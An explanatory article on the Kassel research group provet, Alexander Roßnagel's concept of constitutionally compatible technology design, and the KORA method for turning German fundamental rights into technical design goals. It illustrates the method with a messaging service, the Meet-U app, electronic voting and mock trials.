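# Alexander Roßnagel and provet: designing technology to fit the constitution

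## What is provet, and why does it want fundamental rights to shape technology before it is in use?

The Projektgruppe verfassungsverträgliche Technikgestaltung (provet), or project group for constitutionally compatible technology design, is a research group of lawyers at the University of Kassel. Its members work with computer scientists on information and communication technology. The group aims to build the fundamental rights of the German constitution into technical systems during development. Alexander Roßnagel, a specialist in the law of technology, led the group for three decades before Gerrit Hornung joined him as co-head in 2018.

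provet began as a research project and became an association later. Roßnagel (1987), in *Die Untersuchung der Verfassungsverträglichkeit von Techniksystemen*, put the start of the work in July 1986, within a programme on "socially compatible technology design" run by the state of North Rhine-Westphalia. The registered association, provet e.V., dates from 1988 and had its home in Darmstadt, according to provet's *Rechtsverträgliche Technikgestaltung* (2018), the invitation to the group's anniversary conference. The invitation names no founders. An article from 1990 by the lawyer Johann Bizer and Roßnagel, Bizer and Roßnagel, in *Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik*, does give the authors of the group's early books: Roßnagel, Wedde, Hammer and Pordesch. Volker Hammer and Ulrich Pordesch came back as speakers in 2018 to talk about the vulnerability of the information society, the subject of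 one of those books.

In 1998 the group moved to Roßnagel's chair at Kassel, and the association continued alongside it. Since 2005 provet has also been a department of ITeG, the university's research centre for information system design. Roßnagel initiated the centre with Klaus David and Udo Winand, according to the University of Kassel's *Prof. Dr. jur. Alexander Roßnagel*. Hornung became joint head of provet on 1 May 2018. He had been the group's managing director from 2006 to 2011 and then a professor in Passau, and he returned to Kassel in 2015.

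The *Projektgruppe verfassungsverträgliche Technikgestaltung* (provet) at the University of Kassel says it has two tasks. The first is to develop technology that serves legal goals, in projects on systems such as telephone exchanges, electronic signatures and internet shops. The second is to develop the law so that legal rules remain effective when technology changes. Ministries, other public authorities, foundations, companies and the German Research Foundation pay for the projects.

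### The Basic Law and informational self-determination

Germany's constitution is the Basic Law (Grundgesetz) of 1949. Its opening articles set out the fundamental rights, including human dignity, the free development of one's personality, freedom of expression and the privacy of telecommunications. Article 1 makes these rights directly binding on parliament, the administration and the courts. Anyone who believes that a public authority has violated them can, as a last resort, go to the Federal Constitutional Court, which can strike down statutes. Fundamental rights affect private companies mostly indirectly, through statutes and the way courts interpret them. This difference matters for a programme meant to influence how manufacturers build their products.

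Article 20 of the Basic Law also declares Germany a democratic and social federal state in which all public authority comes from the people. Two-thirds majorities in both legislative chambers can amend most of the constitution, but Article 79 does not allow changes to the principles of Article 20 or the guarantee of human dignity.

No article of the Basic Law mentions data protection. The Federal Constitutional Court derived it in its judgment of 15 December 1983 on a planned national census. In the passage that the University of Bayreuth reproduces, the judges observed that computers could combine separate data collections into a partial or nearly complete picture of a person, and that the person could not adequately control whether it was accurate or how it was used. They reasoned that the psychological pressure of being observed can by itself influence how people behave. Self-determination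 therefore requires, "even under the conditions of modern information processing", that individuals are free to decide what to do and able to act on the decision. This reasoning led the court to recognise a right of informational self-determination, the right to decide about the disclosure and use of one's own data. Parliament may restrict this right by a clear and proportionate statute where an overriding public interest calls for it. Forty years later Roßnagel (2023), in *Meilensteine durch Datenschutz-Entscheidungen*, still presented the right as the foundation of data protection.

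The idea behind provet's programme appears on a smaller scale in the census judgment. The court was concerned that a technical capacity held by the state might discourage people from speaking, assembling or protesting, even though the census did not forbid them to do so.

### From nuclear power to information technology

Roßnagel had reached a similar idea through his work on nuclear energy. The IxTheo catalogue entry *Roßnagel, Alexander 1950-* lists his book *Grundrechte und Kernkraftwerke* ("fundamental rights and nuclear power plants"), which includes the Federal Constitutional Court's decision of 8 August 1978 as an appendix. In that decision, on the fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, the court upheld as constitutional the statute under which authorities licensed such plants. Roßnagel took up a different question in his 1984 book *Radioaktiver Zerfall der Grundrechte?* ("radioactive decay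 of fundamental rights?"), which asks whether a society that depends on nuclear power can keep its freedoms over the long run. He later named this book as the source of the concept of constitutional compatibility (Verfassungsverträglichkeit).

At the German sociology congress of 1986, Roßnagel applied the concept to computers and telecommunications. In the published version, he defined it as the compatibility of the social preconditions and consequences of technical change with the goals of the Basic Law. Assessing it means examining how a technology affects the constitution's ideas of freedom, equality, democracy and limited power. Compatibility is a matter of degree, increasing as a development helps people exercise their rights and decreasing as it narrows those rights.

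Roßnagel insisted that constitutional compatibility differs from constitutionality. A lawyer who finds a practice unlawful today can't assume it will stay unlawful, because the technology may lead to changes in the law. A right can also shrink while its wording stays the same, if courts and citizens get used to a narrower meaning. Someone who then judged the technology by the narrower right would find nothing wrong.

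His test therefore has two steps. The assessor forecasts how the technology will develop within the society around it, what pressure it will put on the constitution, and how the legal system is likely to respond. The assessor then compares the expected result with today's standard of liberty, democratic participation and control of power. The standard stays fixed at today's level so that even a gradual loss of rights is counted as a loss.

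In October 1989 Roßnagel presented the concept as a criterion for assessing technology at the annual conference of FIfF, a German association of computer scientists for peace and social responsibility. The lecture was published as *Verfassungsverträglichkeit* (Roßnagel 1989). The group's book-length study, *Digitalisierung der Grundrechte?* (Roßnagel 1990), followed as the eighth volume of a series from the North Rhine-Westphalian programme. By the mid-1990s the emphasis had moved from assessing technology to designing it. The title of a 1995 chapter, *Verfassungsverträgliche Gestaltung von Informations- und Kommunikationstechniken* (Roßnagel 1995), refers to the constitutionally compatible design of information and communication technologies, whereas the titles of the 1980s referred to examining them.

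### The argument for early design

The case for considering fundamental rights while technology is being developed starts from the empirical claim that technology changes the conditions under which people can use their rights. Roßnagel sorted the effects he expected from information technology into three groups, roughly in order of predictability.

The most predictable change concerned security. Once a society depends on computer networks for vital functions, operators have to guard them against careless or malicious people, and the safeguards restrict those people's freedom. Bizer and Roßnagel illustrated this dependence with a single software error that overloaded all 114 of AT&T's long-distance switching centres in the United States for nine hours in January 1990, causing about 75 million calls to fail. Roßnagel also expected information technology to shift power towards large organisations,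 because it suits their needs better than those of individuals. It would strengthen the police against citizens, corporations against customers and suppliers, and employers against employees and works councils. Changes in everyday behaviour were the hardest to foresee. When the whole telephone network becomes digital, every call leaves data that the state or a company could evaluate, and people who know this may speak less freely.

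Roßnagel offered no measurements to support these forecasts. He also thought the same technology might make direct democracy easier to organise, allow real decentralisation, and improve the help that public administration gives to citizens. A design programme depends on these possible benefits, because if information technology could only damage rights, the sensible advice would be to stop building it.

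The argument also concerns legitimacy. In *Das Demokratie-Verständnis der Verfassung*, a lecture at a Kassel workshop on participatory design, Roßnagel (2016) argued that technology influences the content of laws more strongly than the legislature does. Yet nobody elects the people who make it. Economic interests, earlier technical choices and market decisions determine what gets built, and those involved are often unaware of the consequences for society. Roßnagel concluded that if technology shapes how society develops, democracy and law must shape how technology develops.

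An early case illustrates his claim and shows where it needs qualifying. In 1990 the German parliament set up a federal office for information security, the BSI, to test products and issue security certificates. Manufacturers could sell products without a certificate, so Bizer and Roßnagel objected that the market alone would decide how much security society got. But an elected parliament had chosen this arrangement, and the lead committee had rejected the opposition's alternatives. A market outcome can thus have some democratic backing, at least where parliament has recognized the problem and decided to leave it to buyers and sellers. Roßnagel's point is stronger for technologies that spread before any parliament has discussed them.

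According to provet, building freedom, self-determination, legal certainty and legal protection into technical systems is "the only way left" of achieving them in a society shaped by technology. The reasoning is easy to follow in individual cases. A statute may give people the right to have their data erased, but that right is of little use if the database keeps copies no one can find. As a general claim, "only" goes too far. Courts, regulators, bans and damages also protect rights, and provet's own second task, developing the law, would make little sense if they did not. To justify the programme, it is enough to claim that legal rules often fail when the technology works against them.

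According to the University of Kassel, it is considerably easier and cheaper to take account of legal demands during development than to alter a finished system. The group's self-description gives no figures, but the logic is familiar from engineering. Changing a draft takes some working hours, while changing an installed system can mean replacing equipment, converting data and retraining users. But acting early also has a drawback, which the British scholar David Collingridge described as a dilemma in 1980. While a technology is young and easy to change, its effects are hard to foresee, and by the time they are visible, change has become expensive. Roßnagel's two-step test is exposed to this problem because its first step bases a forecast about the law on forecasts about society and technology, and an error in any of them affects the assessment. Early design is safest where the effect on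 a right follows directly from what the system does, such as recording who called whom, and less safe where the effect depends on how society will adapt.

### Legality and legal compatibility

For the design of particular systems, provet uses the term legal compatibility (Rechtsverträglichkeit), which means fulfilling higher-order legal goals, above all those of the constitution, as far as possible. Legal compatibility, like constitutional compatibility, is a matter of degree, whereas a system is either legal or not, depending on whether it complies with the binding rules in force.

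For example, an online shop may lawfully store a customer's name, address and order, since it needs them to deliver the goods and keep its accounts. If it also secures the data properly and deletes them when the law requires, it is legal. A second shop might let customers collect parcels under a pseudonym and pay with a voucher bought for cash. It would hold much less information about them, so a thief or a curious employee could learn much less. Both shops may be legal, but the second gives customers more control over their data, and by that measure it is more compatible with informational self-determination.

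This makes the concept useful to a developer choosing among lawful options, but it also limits how much it can require. No court orders a company to choose one lawful option over another merely because it is better. The second shop may lose customers who find pseudonyms a nuisance, and it gives up data that its competitors use for advertising. Legal compatibility beyond the required minimum therefore depends on persuasion, demand from buyers, or what Roßnagel called incentives for constitutionally compatible design.

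### Does the constitution supply the goals?

Everything so far assumes that the constitution contains goals definite enough to guide engineers and widely enough accepted to bind them. Roßnagel himself conceded some of the difficulties with this assumption. Apart from Collingridge's dilemma, the other objections here are inferences from his texts and the Basic Law, not from any named critic of provet.

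Roßnagel acknowledged in 1987 that the constitution regulates some areas in more detail than others and has "blind spots". The Basic Law protects the privacy of telecommunications, but it does not specify how many days a telephone company may keep connection records. Getting from the right to a number takes many decisions, which competent lawyers can make differently. provet addresses this difficulty with KORA, a method for deriving technical proposals from legal texts in stages. Such a method can make each decision visible and open to challenge, but two teams starting from the same article may still arrive at different designs.

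Roßnagel measures future developments against today's guarantees so that a slow erosion of rights does not go unnoticed. But technical pressure sometimes leads the law to expand rights, and a fixed standard can miss the new ones. The court articulated informational self-determination in 1983 because computers had created a new danger, and an assessor who had fixed the standard in 1982 would not have found that right on the list. Roßnagel partly meets this objection by counting gains in freedom as well as losses, which makes today's standard a baseline that can be improved on. The assessor must still judge whether a new reading of a right is an improvement or a retreat, and people who disagree about politics will often disagree about that too.

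In 2016 Roßnagel claimed that political and moral goals are contested while "a consensus exists" on the goals of the constitution, which are therefore binding. This is partly right, since parties that agree on little else appeal to the same Basic Law, and a developer who invokes it does not have to defend a private morality. But the agreement is strongest on the most abstract goals. Hardly anyone in German politics opposes freedom or security as such, but people disagree about how much of one to give up for the other. It is also doubtful that consensus makes the goals binding. The Basic Law binds parliament, the administration and the courts because it is valid law, and it would bind them even if half the population disliked it. It binds private manufacturers mostly indirectly, and public approval of its goals does not place a legal duty on them.

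The approach is hardest to apply when rights conflict. Roßnagel expected that some conflicts between freedom and security could be resolved only by limiting one of them. Ordinary systems produce smaller conflicts of this kind. If a hospital records every access to patient files, patients can find out who has read their data without permission, but the hospital can also use the record to track each nurse's working day. The patient's interest in proof and the nurse's interest in not being watched both rest on informational self-determination, so appealing to that right does not settle the conflict. A designer can reduce the conflict, for example by locking the record and opening it only when someone complains, but someone must still decide whose interest gives way and how far.

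The lawyers and computer scientists who make that choice in provet's projects, by working out what the constitution demands of a system, are not elected either. In the same lecture, Roßnagel called the democratic legitimacy of executive decisions questionable where a long chain of appointments separates officials from voters and vague legal terms give those officials wide discretion over vital matters. A research group that turns "self-determination" into a list of functions has at least as much discretion, and not even a chain of appointments connects it to voters. This does little harm as long as the group's results are proposals that a developer may accept or refuse. It becomes more of a problem if people treat the results as what the constitution requires, because they then give a contestable choice the authority of the Basic Law.

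Roßnagel gave a partial reply in the lecture. He proposed opening the design of technology to participation, either by the public at large or through advisory boards whose members represent the interests affected. He limited this to technology that serves the public interest or has effects on it, which would include a health card. Participants would help to spell out the constitution's goals and the public interests it does not mention, and to assess a technology's opportunities and risks for both. In the hospital, patients and nurses would then take part when the designers decide who may open the access record.

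This kind of participation adds knowledge that lawyers and engineers lack and makes the people harmed by a design harder to overlook. It does not fully settle whether the process is legitimate, because someone has to choose the board's members, and well-organised interests find representatives more easily than scattered ones. Roßnagel's slides also contain no rule for cases where a board prefers a design that the lawyers consider worse for fundamental rights. The board would be only advisory if the lawyers prevailed. Letting the board prevail would mean that the constitution was no longer the final standard, which would fit poorly with Roßnagel's own view that fundamental rights limit what majorities may decide.

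His other reply is that parliament should make the weightier choices. Legislators often aim for technological neutrality, writing rules that don't refer to any particular technology so that the rules don't become outdated with it. Roßnagel wanted only a limited neutrality, in which parliament regulates the technical functions that matter for fundamental rights but leaves open which product or technique performs them. A statute on hospital systems could, for instance, require that access records stay sealed until a patient complains, without naming any software. An elected body would then have decided between the interests of patient and nurse, and the manufacturer would have a binding duty instead of an appeal to constitutional goals. The drawback is that parliament has to understand the technology well enough to pick the right functions, and to do so before the systems are in every hospital.

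## How does KORA turn a constitutional right into a technical design?

KORA is short for Konkretisierung rechtlicher Anforderungen ("making legal requirements concrete"). Article 10 of the Basic Law shows why engineers need such a method. Its first paragraph declares the privacy of correspondence, posts and telecommunications inviolable. An engineer planning a messaging service can learn from this that messages deserve protection, but not who might try to read them, where in the network that could happen, or what the software should do about it.

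Engineers struggle even with ordinary statutes, which are more detailed than a constitution. Hoffmann, Schulz and colleagues (2015), in *Legal Compatibility as a Characteristic of Sociotechnical Systems*, explain that someone has to find the relevant laws, extract duties from texts full of cross-references, and keep up with amendments. In response, some computer scientists have translated statutes into formal models. Simić-Draws, Neumann and colleagues (2013), in *Holistic and Law Compatible IT Security Evaluation*, point to work that converted an American health insurance act into rights, obligations and constraints. That approach depends on clearly formulated rules, and a constitution has few of them.

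provet developed its method on office telephones. Hammer, Pordesch and Roßnagel (1993), in *Betriebliche Telefon- und ISDN-Anlagen rechtsgemäß gestaltet*, dealt with the lawful design of company telephone systems, including those using ISDN, the digital telephone standard of the time. Later publications from the group cite this 254-page book as the source of KORA. Hoffmann's team extracted 25 design goals from it, 11 of which concern users' freedom to agree to a function or switch it off. The emphasis makes sense for equipment that an employer buys and the staff have to use.

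### From Article 10 to encryption

The method has four steps, each with its own result. In his 2016 lecture, Roßnagel explained that legal requirements apply to a field of application, legal criteria to the support that technology gives, technical design goals to functions, and design proposals to a particular technology. Lawyers and computer scientists are supposed to work together throughout, although their shares of the work change.

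Hoffmann and colleagues use Article 10 as an example but give only the start and end of the derivation. The secrecy of telecommunications leads to a requirement of communication privacy, and automatic encryption fulfils it. The intermediate steps given here are a reconstruction, not provet's own text, and assume a messaging service that a company runs for its staff.

Before the first step, the team selects the provisions relevant to the system, from European law, the Basic Law or ordinary statutes. It then asks what social function each provision protects and how the technology could strengthen or endanger that function. The team turns the answers into legal requirements, written in legal language without technical features. Article 10 protects people's ability to talk freely at a distance even though they must entrust their words to a carrier. In the messaging service, the words pass through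 routers and a company server, where a technician, a manager or an intruder could read them. The resulting requirement is communication privacy.

Lawyers often carry out this step, including the risk analysis. Simić-Draws and colleagues, several of whom belonged to provet, concede that the analysis is usually less expert and less structured than a professional security evaluation. An oversight here affects all the later steps. For example, a team that considers only outside hackers may design a service whose data management can read.

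Legal criteria describe how the technology can meet a requirement, without yet choosing a technical, organisational or legal solution. The team keeps to legal terms but moves closer to technical ones, so the lawyers need to know what the system can do. Two criteria seem sensible for the messaging service: only the sender and the intended recipients can learn a message's contents, and this protection does not depend on the users' skill or effort.

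Provet's own work supports the second criterion. After the revelations about American mass surveillance in 2013, the German interior minister advised citizens and companies to encrypt their internet communication themselves. Johannes and Roßnagel examined such self-protection in *Der Rechtsrahmen für einen Selbstschutz der Grundrechte in der Digitalen Welt*, a study published in March 2016. They found, for example, that users can usually make themselves anonymous, but that doing so mostly takes some effort and means losing some performance or functions. They thought that protection built into services by providers would meet constitutional requirements better and reach a higher degree of legal compatibility.

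The team must use judgement here to decide how far a criterion reaches. The Basic Law requires elections to be secret but does not specify for how long. In a study of online voting, Simić-Draws and colleagues decided that the link between voter and ballot must stay hidden for at least the voter's lifetime, because someone who discovered it later could pressure the voter at a future election. The argument is sound, but the lifetime requirement comes from the lawyers rather than the text of the constitution.

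In the third step, the team moves from legal to technical language. It turns the criteria into technical design goals, the elementary functions that the system needs, and the computer scientists' knowledge becomes more important. Lawyers and computer scientists can easily misunderstand each other here. *A Model-Based Framework for Simplified Collaboration of Legal and Software Experts* (Boltz, Sterz and colleagues, 2022), which is separate from KORA, gives anonymisation as an example. A data set can meet one profession's standard and fail the other's, because lawyers assess anonymisation by the cost and time someone would need to identify a person again, while computer scientists often use mathematical definitions such as k-anonymity, under which each record looks the same as at least k − 1 others.

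The messaging service would have two design goals, neither tied to a particular technique. The content of a message should be unreadable along the whole path from the sender's device to the recipient's, and this protection should apply from the first message, without the user changing any settings.

In *Deducing technical requirements from legal regulations* (2012), slides for the SecVote meeting on electronic voting, the computer scientist Melanie Volkamer described two ways to find such goals. A team can list what an attacker might do and set a goal to counter each threat, or it can collect security goals from the technical literature and match them to the legal criteria. With either approach, the team must still decide which threats it may ignore.

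The lawyers can object to that decision. In the voting study, the computer scientists first assumed that the connection between the voter's device and the server was confidential. The team rejected this as legally unacceptable for parliamentary elections, because an attacker could access the traffic through a Wi-Fi router and the computer scientists had specified no measure to prevent this. The voting system itself therefore had to protect the connection. The team also required that the length of a transmitted vote reveal nothing about the choices in it, which encryption does not guarantee.

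Legal texts rarely specify how much security is enough. Engineers can calculate the probability of damage, but they then need a legal threshold for what is tolerable. Simić-Draws and colleagues mention that the provet lawyer Philipp Richter drafted such a calculation for online voting in 2012, but it had not entered any legal provision. The alternative is a list of threats that the system must withstand, with everything else accepted as remaining risk. Roßnagel had written about both approaches in nuclear law in 1997. A list is clear and testable, but it gives considerable power to the experts who draw it up.

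In the last step, the team discusses feasible ways to reach the goals and recommends specific ones as design proposals. Each proposal has to serve at least one goal. For the messaging service, the proposal is automatic end-to-end encryption. The sender's device encrypts every message, and only the recipient's device can decrypt it. A simpler design would encrypt messages between each device and the server but leave them readable on the server. This would stop an eavesdropper on the Wi-Fi network, but the company's technicians could still read the messages, so the design would fail the criterion that only the sender and recipients can learn the content.

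Technical and economic judgement matters most at this point. End-to-end encryption stops the company server from scanning messages for viruses or searching an archive, and an employee who loses a key may lose old messages. The company could also decide against encryption. Hoffmann and colleagues say this would not be illegal, so the proposal describes a design that would serve Article 10 better, but the company has no duty to adopt it.

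Simić-Draws and colleagues stress that the team may have to go back to any step after seeing the result of another. For example, if lost keys turn out to be a serious problem, the team may need another criterion about access to one's own messages. Design goals and proposals also sometimes overlap. A goal is supposed to leave the solution open, but of the seven goals about control over access to data that Hoffmann and colleagues collected from earlier projects, three already prescribed encryption.

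### What the steps make traceable

The chain lets a developer trace a function back to its legal source. Suppose a manager wants to drop end-to-end encryption so that the server can search old messages. The team can show that this would abandon the goal of keeping messages unreadable along the whole path, and with it the criterion that only the sender and recipients learn the content. The manager can then dispute the criterion, accept the loss, or ask for a search function that runs on the employees' own devices. Without the intermediate steps, they would have to weigh a product feature directly against a fundamental right, and it would be much harder to see exactly what they disagreed about.

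A written chain is also useful to people outside the project. A works council, for example, could check whether the team had considered the employer as a possible reader, but only if the team recorded the alternatives it rejected as well as the ones it chose.

Hoffmann and colleagues also expect a design derived from the constitution to need fewer alterations, because the constitution's basic goals change less often than detailed statutes. Developers can derive requirements from these goals even where no detailed rule exists. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that different countries' fundamental goals are more alike than their detailed rules, which would help a product sold in several countries.

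The claim about durability has some support. The projects behind the 2015 paper relied partly on the European Data Protection Directive and the German data protection act of the time. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation replaced the directive in 2018 and kept the principle of collecting as little personal data as possible. A system built around that goal needed less rethinking than one built around particular legal provisions. But a legally compatible system must still comply with current law, so if parliament obliged providers to store certain data, a service designed to avoid storing them would have to change, however well it served the constitution.

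### Different teams and conflicting rights

Two competent teams using KORA could design the messaging service differently. Article 10 protects both the content of communication and its circumstances, including who contacted whom and when. A team that starts from this protection would add a criterion about hiding contacts. Encrypting the content would not satisfy that criterion, because the server would still need to know where to deliver each message. The team might propose sending messages through a chain of relays that obscures the sender, which would make the service slower and more expensive. KORA does not determine whether the extra protection is worth the delay and expense in a company of fifty people.

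In her SecVote slides, Volkamer similarly refers to many different technical interpretations of the same election principles in research on electronic voting. She describes KORA as a manual process that professionals work through in interdisciplinary projects. Software might take over part of this work. ITeG's workshop notice *Konkretisierung rechtlicher Anforderungen* (2020) invited researchers to explore combining KORA with a software-based method from the Technical University of Berlin. But even in the partly automated framework of Boltz and colleagues, legal experts derive the rules by hand before a program checks the software design against them.

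Conflicts between criteria are harder still. The 2015 paper shows that a conflict like the one over the hospital's access records recurs across systems, because checking afterwards what happened to personal data requires records, which are themselves personal data that a system should keep to a minimum. Simić-Draws and colleagues say that the team then has to weigh the proposals against each other on legal grounds. *Towards a Design Science Research Process for Legal Compliance by Design* (2024) likewise says that where several legal provisions apply to one system, only legal reasoning can resolve the tension between them.

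Researchers from provet and Darmstadt did try to put part of this balancing into formulas. In 2013 Neumann, Kahlert and colleagues, in *Informatische Modellierung der Prinzipien des gesetzlichen Gestaltungsspielraums im Hinblick auf Wahlsysteme*, compared a proposed voting system with the existing one. They gave each system a grade G(w) for every election principle w, such as secrecy or universal access, and set three conditions:

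- The total must not fall: Σ [G_new(w) − G_old(w)] ≥ 0.
- The gap between any two principles in the new system must not exceed the largest gap in the old one: G_new(a) − G_new(b) ≤ max [G_old(a) − G_old(b)].
- The weakest principle in the new system must do at least as well as the weakest in the old one: min G_new(w) ≥ min G_old(w).

Suppose, with invented figures, that the old system scores 0.9 for secrecy, 0.8 for public scrutiny and 0.6 for universal access, and the new one scores 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The total rises from 2.3 to 2.4, the gap between the highest and lowest scores shrinks from 0.3 to 0.2, and the lowest score rises from 0.6 to 0.7. The new system passes even though its ballots are less secret. This is consistent with German constitutional law. In 1967, the Federal Constitutional Court accepted postal voting because a gain in participation could justify some loss of secrecy.

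Calculating with the grades is simple, but assigning them takes judgement. The researchers suggested user studies to grade usability and an analysis of possible attacks to grade security. They also had to combine several grades into one for each principle. If three requirements score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, the lowest grade is 0.5 and the average is about 0.77, and the choice between them can decide whether a system passes. Neumann and colleagues regarded the lowest grade as the cautious option that fits their model. Adding the grades also assumes that a tenth of a point of secrecy is worth as much as a tenth of a point of access, which is a legal judgement.

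A system that meets all three conditions counts as legally defensible. Any other system goes back to lawyers and computer scientists, who decide case by case, so the formulas are not meant to replace lawyers. The model covers only the election principles. Its developers left informational self-determination and the secrecy of telecommunications to later research, so it would not help the team designing the messaging service.

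### KORA for drafting rules

KORA can also help people write laws, which is the subject of Kahlert's *Rechtsgestaltung mit der Methode KORA* (2014). In the encryption example, if the team stops at the technical design goals, it has a list of functions that parliament could make binding without prescribing a product. A statute might require messaging providers to keep content unreadable to everyone but the sender and recipients, from the first message on, and let the providers choose the technique. This would match the limited technological neutrality that Roßnagel favours. The project behind Johannes and Roßnagel's study raised the question of how far the law can require providers to build such protection into their services.

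## What happened when the approach was applied to real systems?

Researchers at Kassel have used KORA, or methods related to it, in projects on a phone app, voting machines and a voice assistant. They have also staged mock trials to find out how lawyers would judge such systems. This work can provide evidence on whether developers get requirements they can use and, though this is much harder to show, whether users of the finished system are better protected than they would otherwise have been.

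### Meet-U, an app for meeting friends

Meet-U was a phone app for arranging to meet friends, for example at a cinema or a birthday party. It suggested activities, helped users agree on a date and guided them to the place. Geihs, Evers and Niemczyk (2014) explain in *VENUS meets SEMAT* that the app used the phone's sensors, contacts and calendar to adapt to the situation, and that it connected automatically to nearby services. Personal data could therefore reach a service without the user noticing.

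The first version of the app followed only requirements from computer science. It did not meet users' needs in a usability test, and a legal evaluation showed that it did not even comply with the law. *Designing Socio-technical Applications for Ubiquitous Computing* (Comes, Evers and colleagues, 2012) describes the redesign. The team included Roßnagel and another lawyer, along with computer scientists and specialists in usability and trust.

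The team began with a business model and three scenarios of people using the app. The lawyers also reviewed the business model, because a service that makes its money illegally is still illegal however well its software is designed. The team then used KORA's first three steps to derive technical design goals from fundamental rights, and similar procedures to derive requirements for usability and trust. About half of all the requirements came from the experts in law, usability and trust. This suggests that computer scientists working alone would have missed a good deal, but the figure combines all three fields, so it doesn't show how much the lawyers contributed.

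Everyone involved negotiated the requirements in a workshop. They wrote a glossary of terms that the disciplines understood differently, merged requirements that meant the same thing, and looked for joint solutions where requirements conflicted. If they found none, they dropped the requirement with the lower priority. They could therefore drop a requirement derived from a fundamental right if they had ranked a conflicting commercial or technical requirement higher.

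Some results were small, such as a legal notice that users could always reach in two clicks. Users could also cancel any change the app made automatically, and the app explained why it asked for a piece of profile information and what would happen if they withheld it. The lawyers' review of the data flows led to a larger change. The draft design sent the user's position and destination directly to an outside navigation service, along with the phone's internet address. The team instead used Meet-U's own server as a proxy for these requests, to make it harder for the navigation service to identify the user. Meet-U's operator still handled the position, so users had to trust the operator instead of the navigation company.

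The experts judged the new design to be lawful, and more usable and trustworthy than the old one. But they had helped to create it, and no users had tried it yet. The redesign also drew on three kinds of expertise at once, so even a clear improvement would not show what KORA achieved by itself. *Meet-U* (2014) describes a later laboratory experiment with 283 undergraduates. Such an experiment can show whether people understand and accept an app, but not who obtains their data over months of everyday use.

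Comes and colleagues counted the very high overall effort as a weakness of their approach. The experts had to attend many workshops and review draft after draft. Meet-U was one of three demonstration systems in VENUS, a project on computing that works unnoticed in everyday surroundings. VENUS was funded by LOEWE, the research programme of the state of Hesse. According to LOEWE's final report, the project spent 5.2 million euros of the programme's money between 2010 and 2013 and involved 79 research staff. That money also paid for basic research and many doctorates, so it is not what it costs to apply KORA to an app. Still, few software companies could bring together a comparable team. Comes and colleagues expected the same expert requirements to recur, and proposed collecting them as reusable templates, called requirement patterns, to save later projects some of the work.

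### Requirements that recur

Four members of the Meet-U team, including Roßnagel, took part in the review by Hoffmann and colleagues that produced such patterns. The reviewers searched for publications with requirements for legally compatible systems and selected eight, published between 1993 and 2011. These dealt with telephone systems, electronic signatures, mobile commerce, multimedia assistants, RFID radio chips, software agents, location services and internet elections. The reviewers extracted 152 requirements, which were technical design goals in KORA's terms. They sorted these into 15 categories, discussing disagreements until they reached consensus, and then grouped the categories into broader areas. Eleven requirements were too specific to a particular system to fit anywhere.

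| Area | Requirements | Example of what a system should do |
|---|---:|---|
| Avoiding personal data | 35 | Delete a user's old position when a new one arrives |
| Information security | 31 | Keep unauthorised people away from data and functions |
| Freedom of decision | 24 | Let users switch individual functions off |
| Transparency | 26 | Show users when a microphone is collecting data |
| Traceability | 16 | Keep time-stamped records of how it handles personal data |
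| Usability | 9 | Let users undo an entry |
| Unassigned | 11 | |

The reviewers wrote 15 requirement patterns for the first five areas, and three lawyers checked them. They wrote none for usability because its nine requirements differed too much. An analyst planning a new location service could adapt the wording of the deletion pattern without first working through the Basic Law and several statutes.

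Traceability conflicts with avoiding personal data, as it did with the hospital's access records. If an employee suspects a manager of using a location service to look up her position at weekends, she can prove it only with a record of each query. Identification causes a similar conflict. Eight requirements are that people can use the system anonymously or under a pseudonym, while eight others are that the system can identify the person behind a statement, for instance by an electronic signature.

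Hoffmann and colleagues tell developers to recognize these opposing goals and balance them, but the patterns do not determine how. They prefer to store personal data under the user's control, which would partly resolve the conflict. The location service could keep the record of queries on the employee's phone, where the manager cannot read it. But the employer would then have no record of its own for answering a false accusation.

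Hoffmann and colleagues also warn that their patterns alone cannot guarantee legality, because special laws may apply in some fields. The patterns mostly concern data protection, and the researchers left testing them with analysts in companies to later research. The number of requirements in an area does not indicate its importance, because it depends heavily on which systems the eight publications covered. The 1993 book on telephone systems contributed nothing on avoiding personal data, while the studies of multimedia assistants and software agents together supplied 65 of the 152 requirements.

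The selection of publications matters even more for what the review can prove, because the reviewers chose them partly for their authors' shared understanding of legal compatibility, and Roßnagel co-wrote three of the eight. The recurring requirements show that lawyers trained in this approach reach similar results for quite different technologies, which is good evidence that it produces usable requirements. They don't show that lawyers from another school would reach the same ones. The reviewers also did not examine how the systems affected their users.

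### Voting machines after the ruling of 2009

For electronic voting, the Federal Constitutional Court had already done part of the derivation. Some German municipalities had used voting machines since 1999. On 3 March 2009, the court ruled that the machines then in use and the federal ordinance permitting them were unconstitutional. It reasoned that democratic elections must be open to public scrutiny, so citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting reliably and without special technical knowledge. The machines stored votes only electronically, so voters could not see whether their choices had been recorded correctly. The court did not rule out electronic voting in principle.

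From 2010 to 2014, the German Research Foundation (DFG) funded a project by Roßnagel and the computer scientists Johannes Buchmann and Melanie Volkamer on how an electronic voting system could satisfy the ruling. They derived requirements from the ruling and used them to analyse two kinds of system, one that gives voters a plain-text receipt and one that gives them an encrypted receipt. The DFG's project description, *Constitutional Compliant Electronic Voting*, lists the planned results as prototypes, a procedure for evaluating and certifying them, and a draft of a new ordinance.

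The court had left much open, including the choice between two kinds of receipt. Voters without technical knowledge can check a readable slip against the vote they cast, and officials can count the slips by hand. But voters must not take the slips home, because they could then prove to a vote buyer or a bullying relative how they had voted. Voters can take an encrypted receipt home without revealing their vote, and it can allow them to check later that the vote was included in the count. But few voters can follow the cryptography behind this check, which makes it harder to meet the court's demand that scrutiny require no special knowledge.

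The lawyers had less discretion here than in the Meet-U project because the court had already turned the general principle of democracy into a standard that engineers could apply to a machine, much as KORA's first two steps do. The project is therefore a favourable case for the method, and designers who start from a bare article of the Basic Law can't count on such help. Germany still used paper ballots in the federal election of 2025, so no federal election has tested whether voters would check their receipts.

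### Trying out technology in mock trials

provet also developed a way to test systems before they come into general use. In a simulation study, practitioners work with a technology on realistic but invented cases. Organisers can provoke failures and disputes that would do real damage outside the simulation, and they can do this while a system is still a prototype. When the cases go to a mock court, judges and lawyers have to argue about the technology, which can bring out problems that a single written legal opinion would miss.

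The group first applied the approach to its own profession, law. Kumbruck (1992), in *Differenz Als Leitbild Der Technikentwicklung*, reported on a trial in which law firms and courts handled case files with e-mail and electronic signatures. Roßnagel and Bizer (1994), in *Die Simulationsstudie Rechtspflege*, then presented the simulation study as a new method for designing technology. Lawyers were convenient test users who also knew from experience what a document must prove in a dispute.

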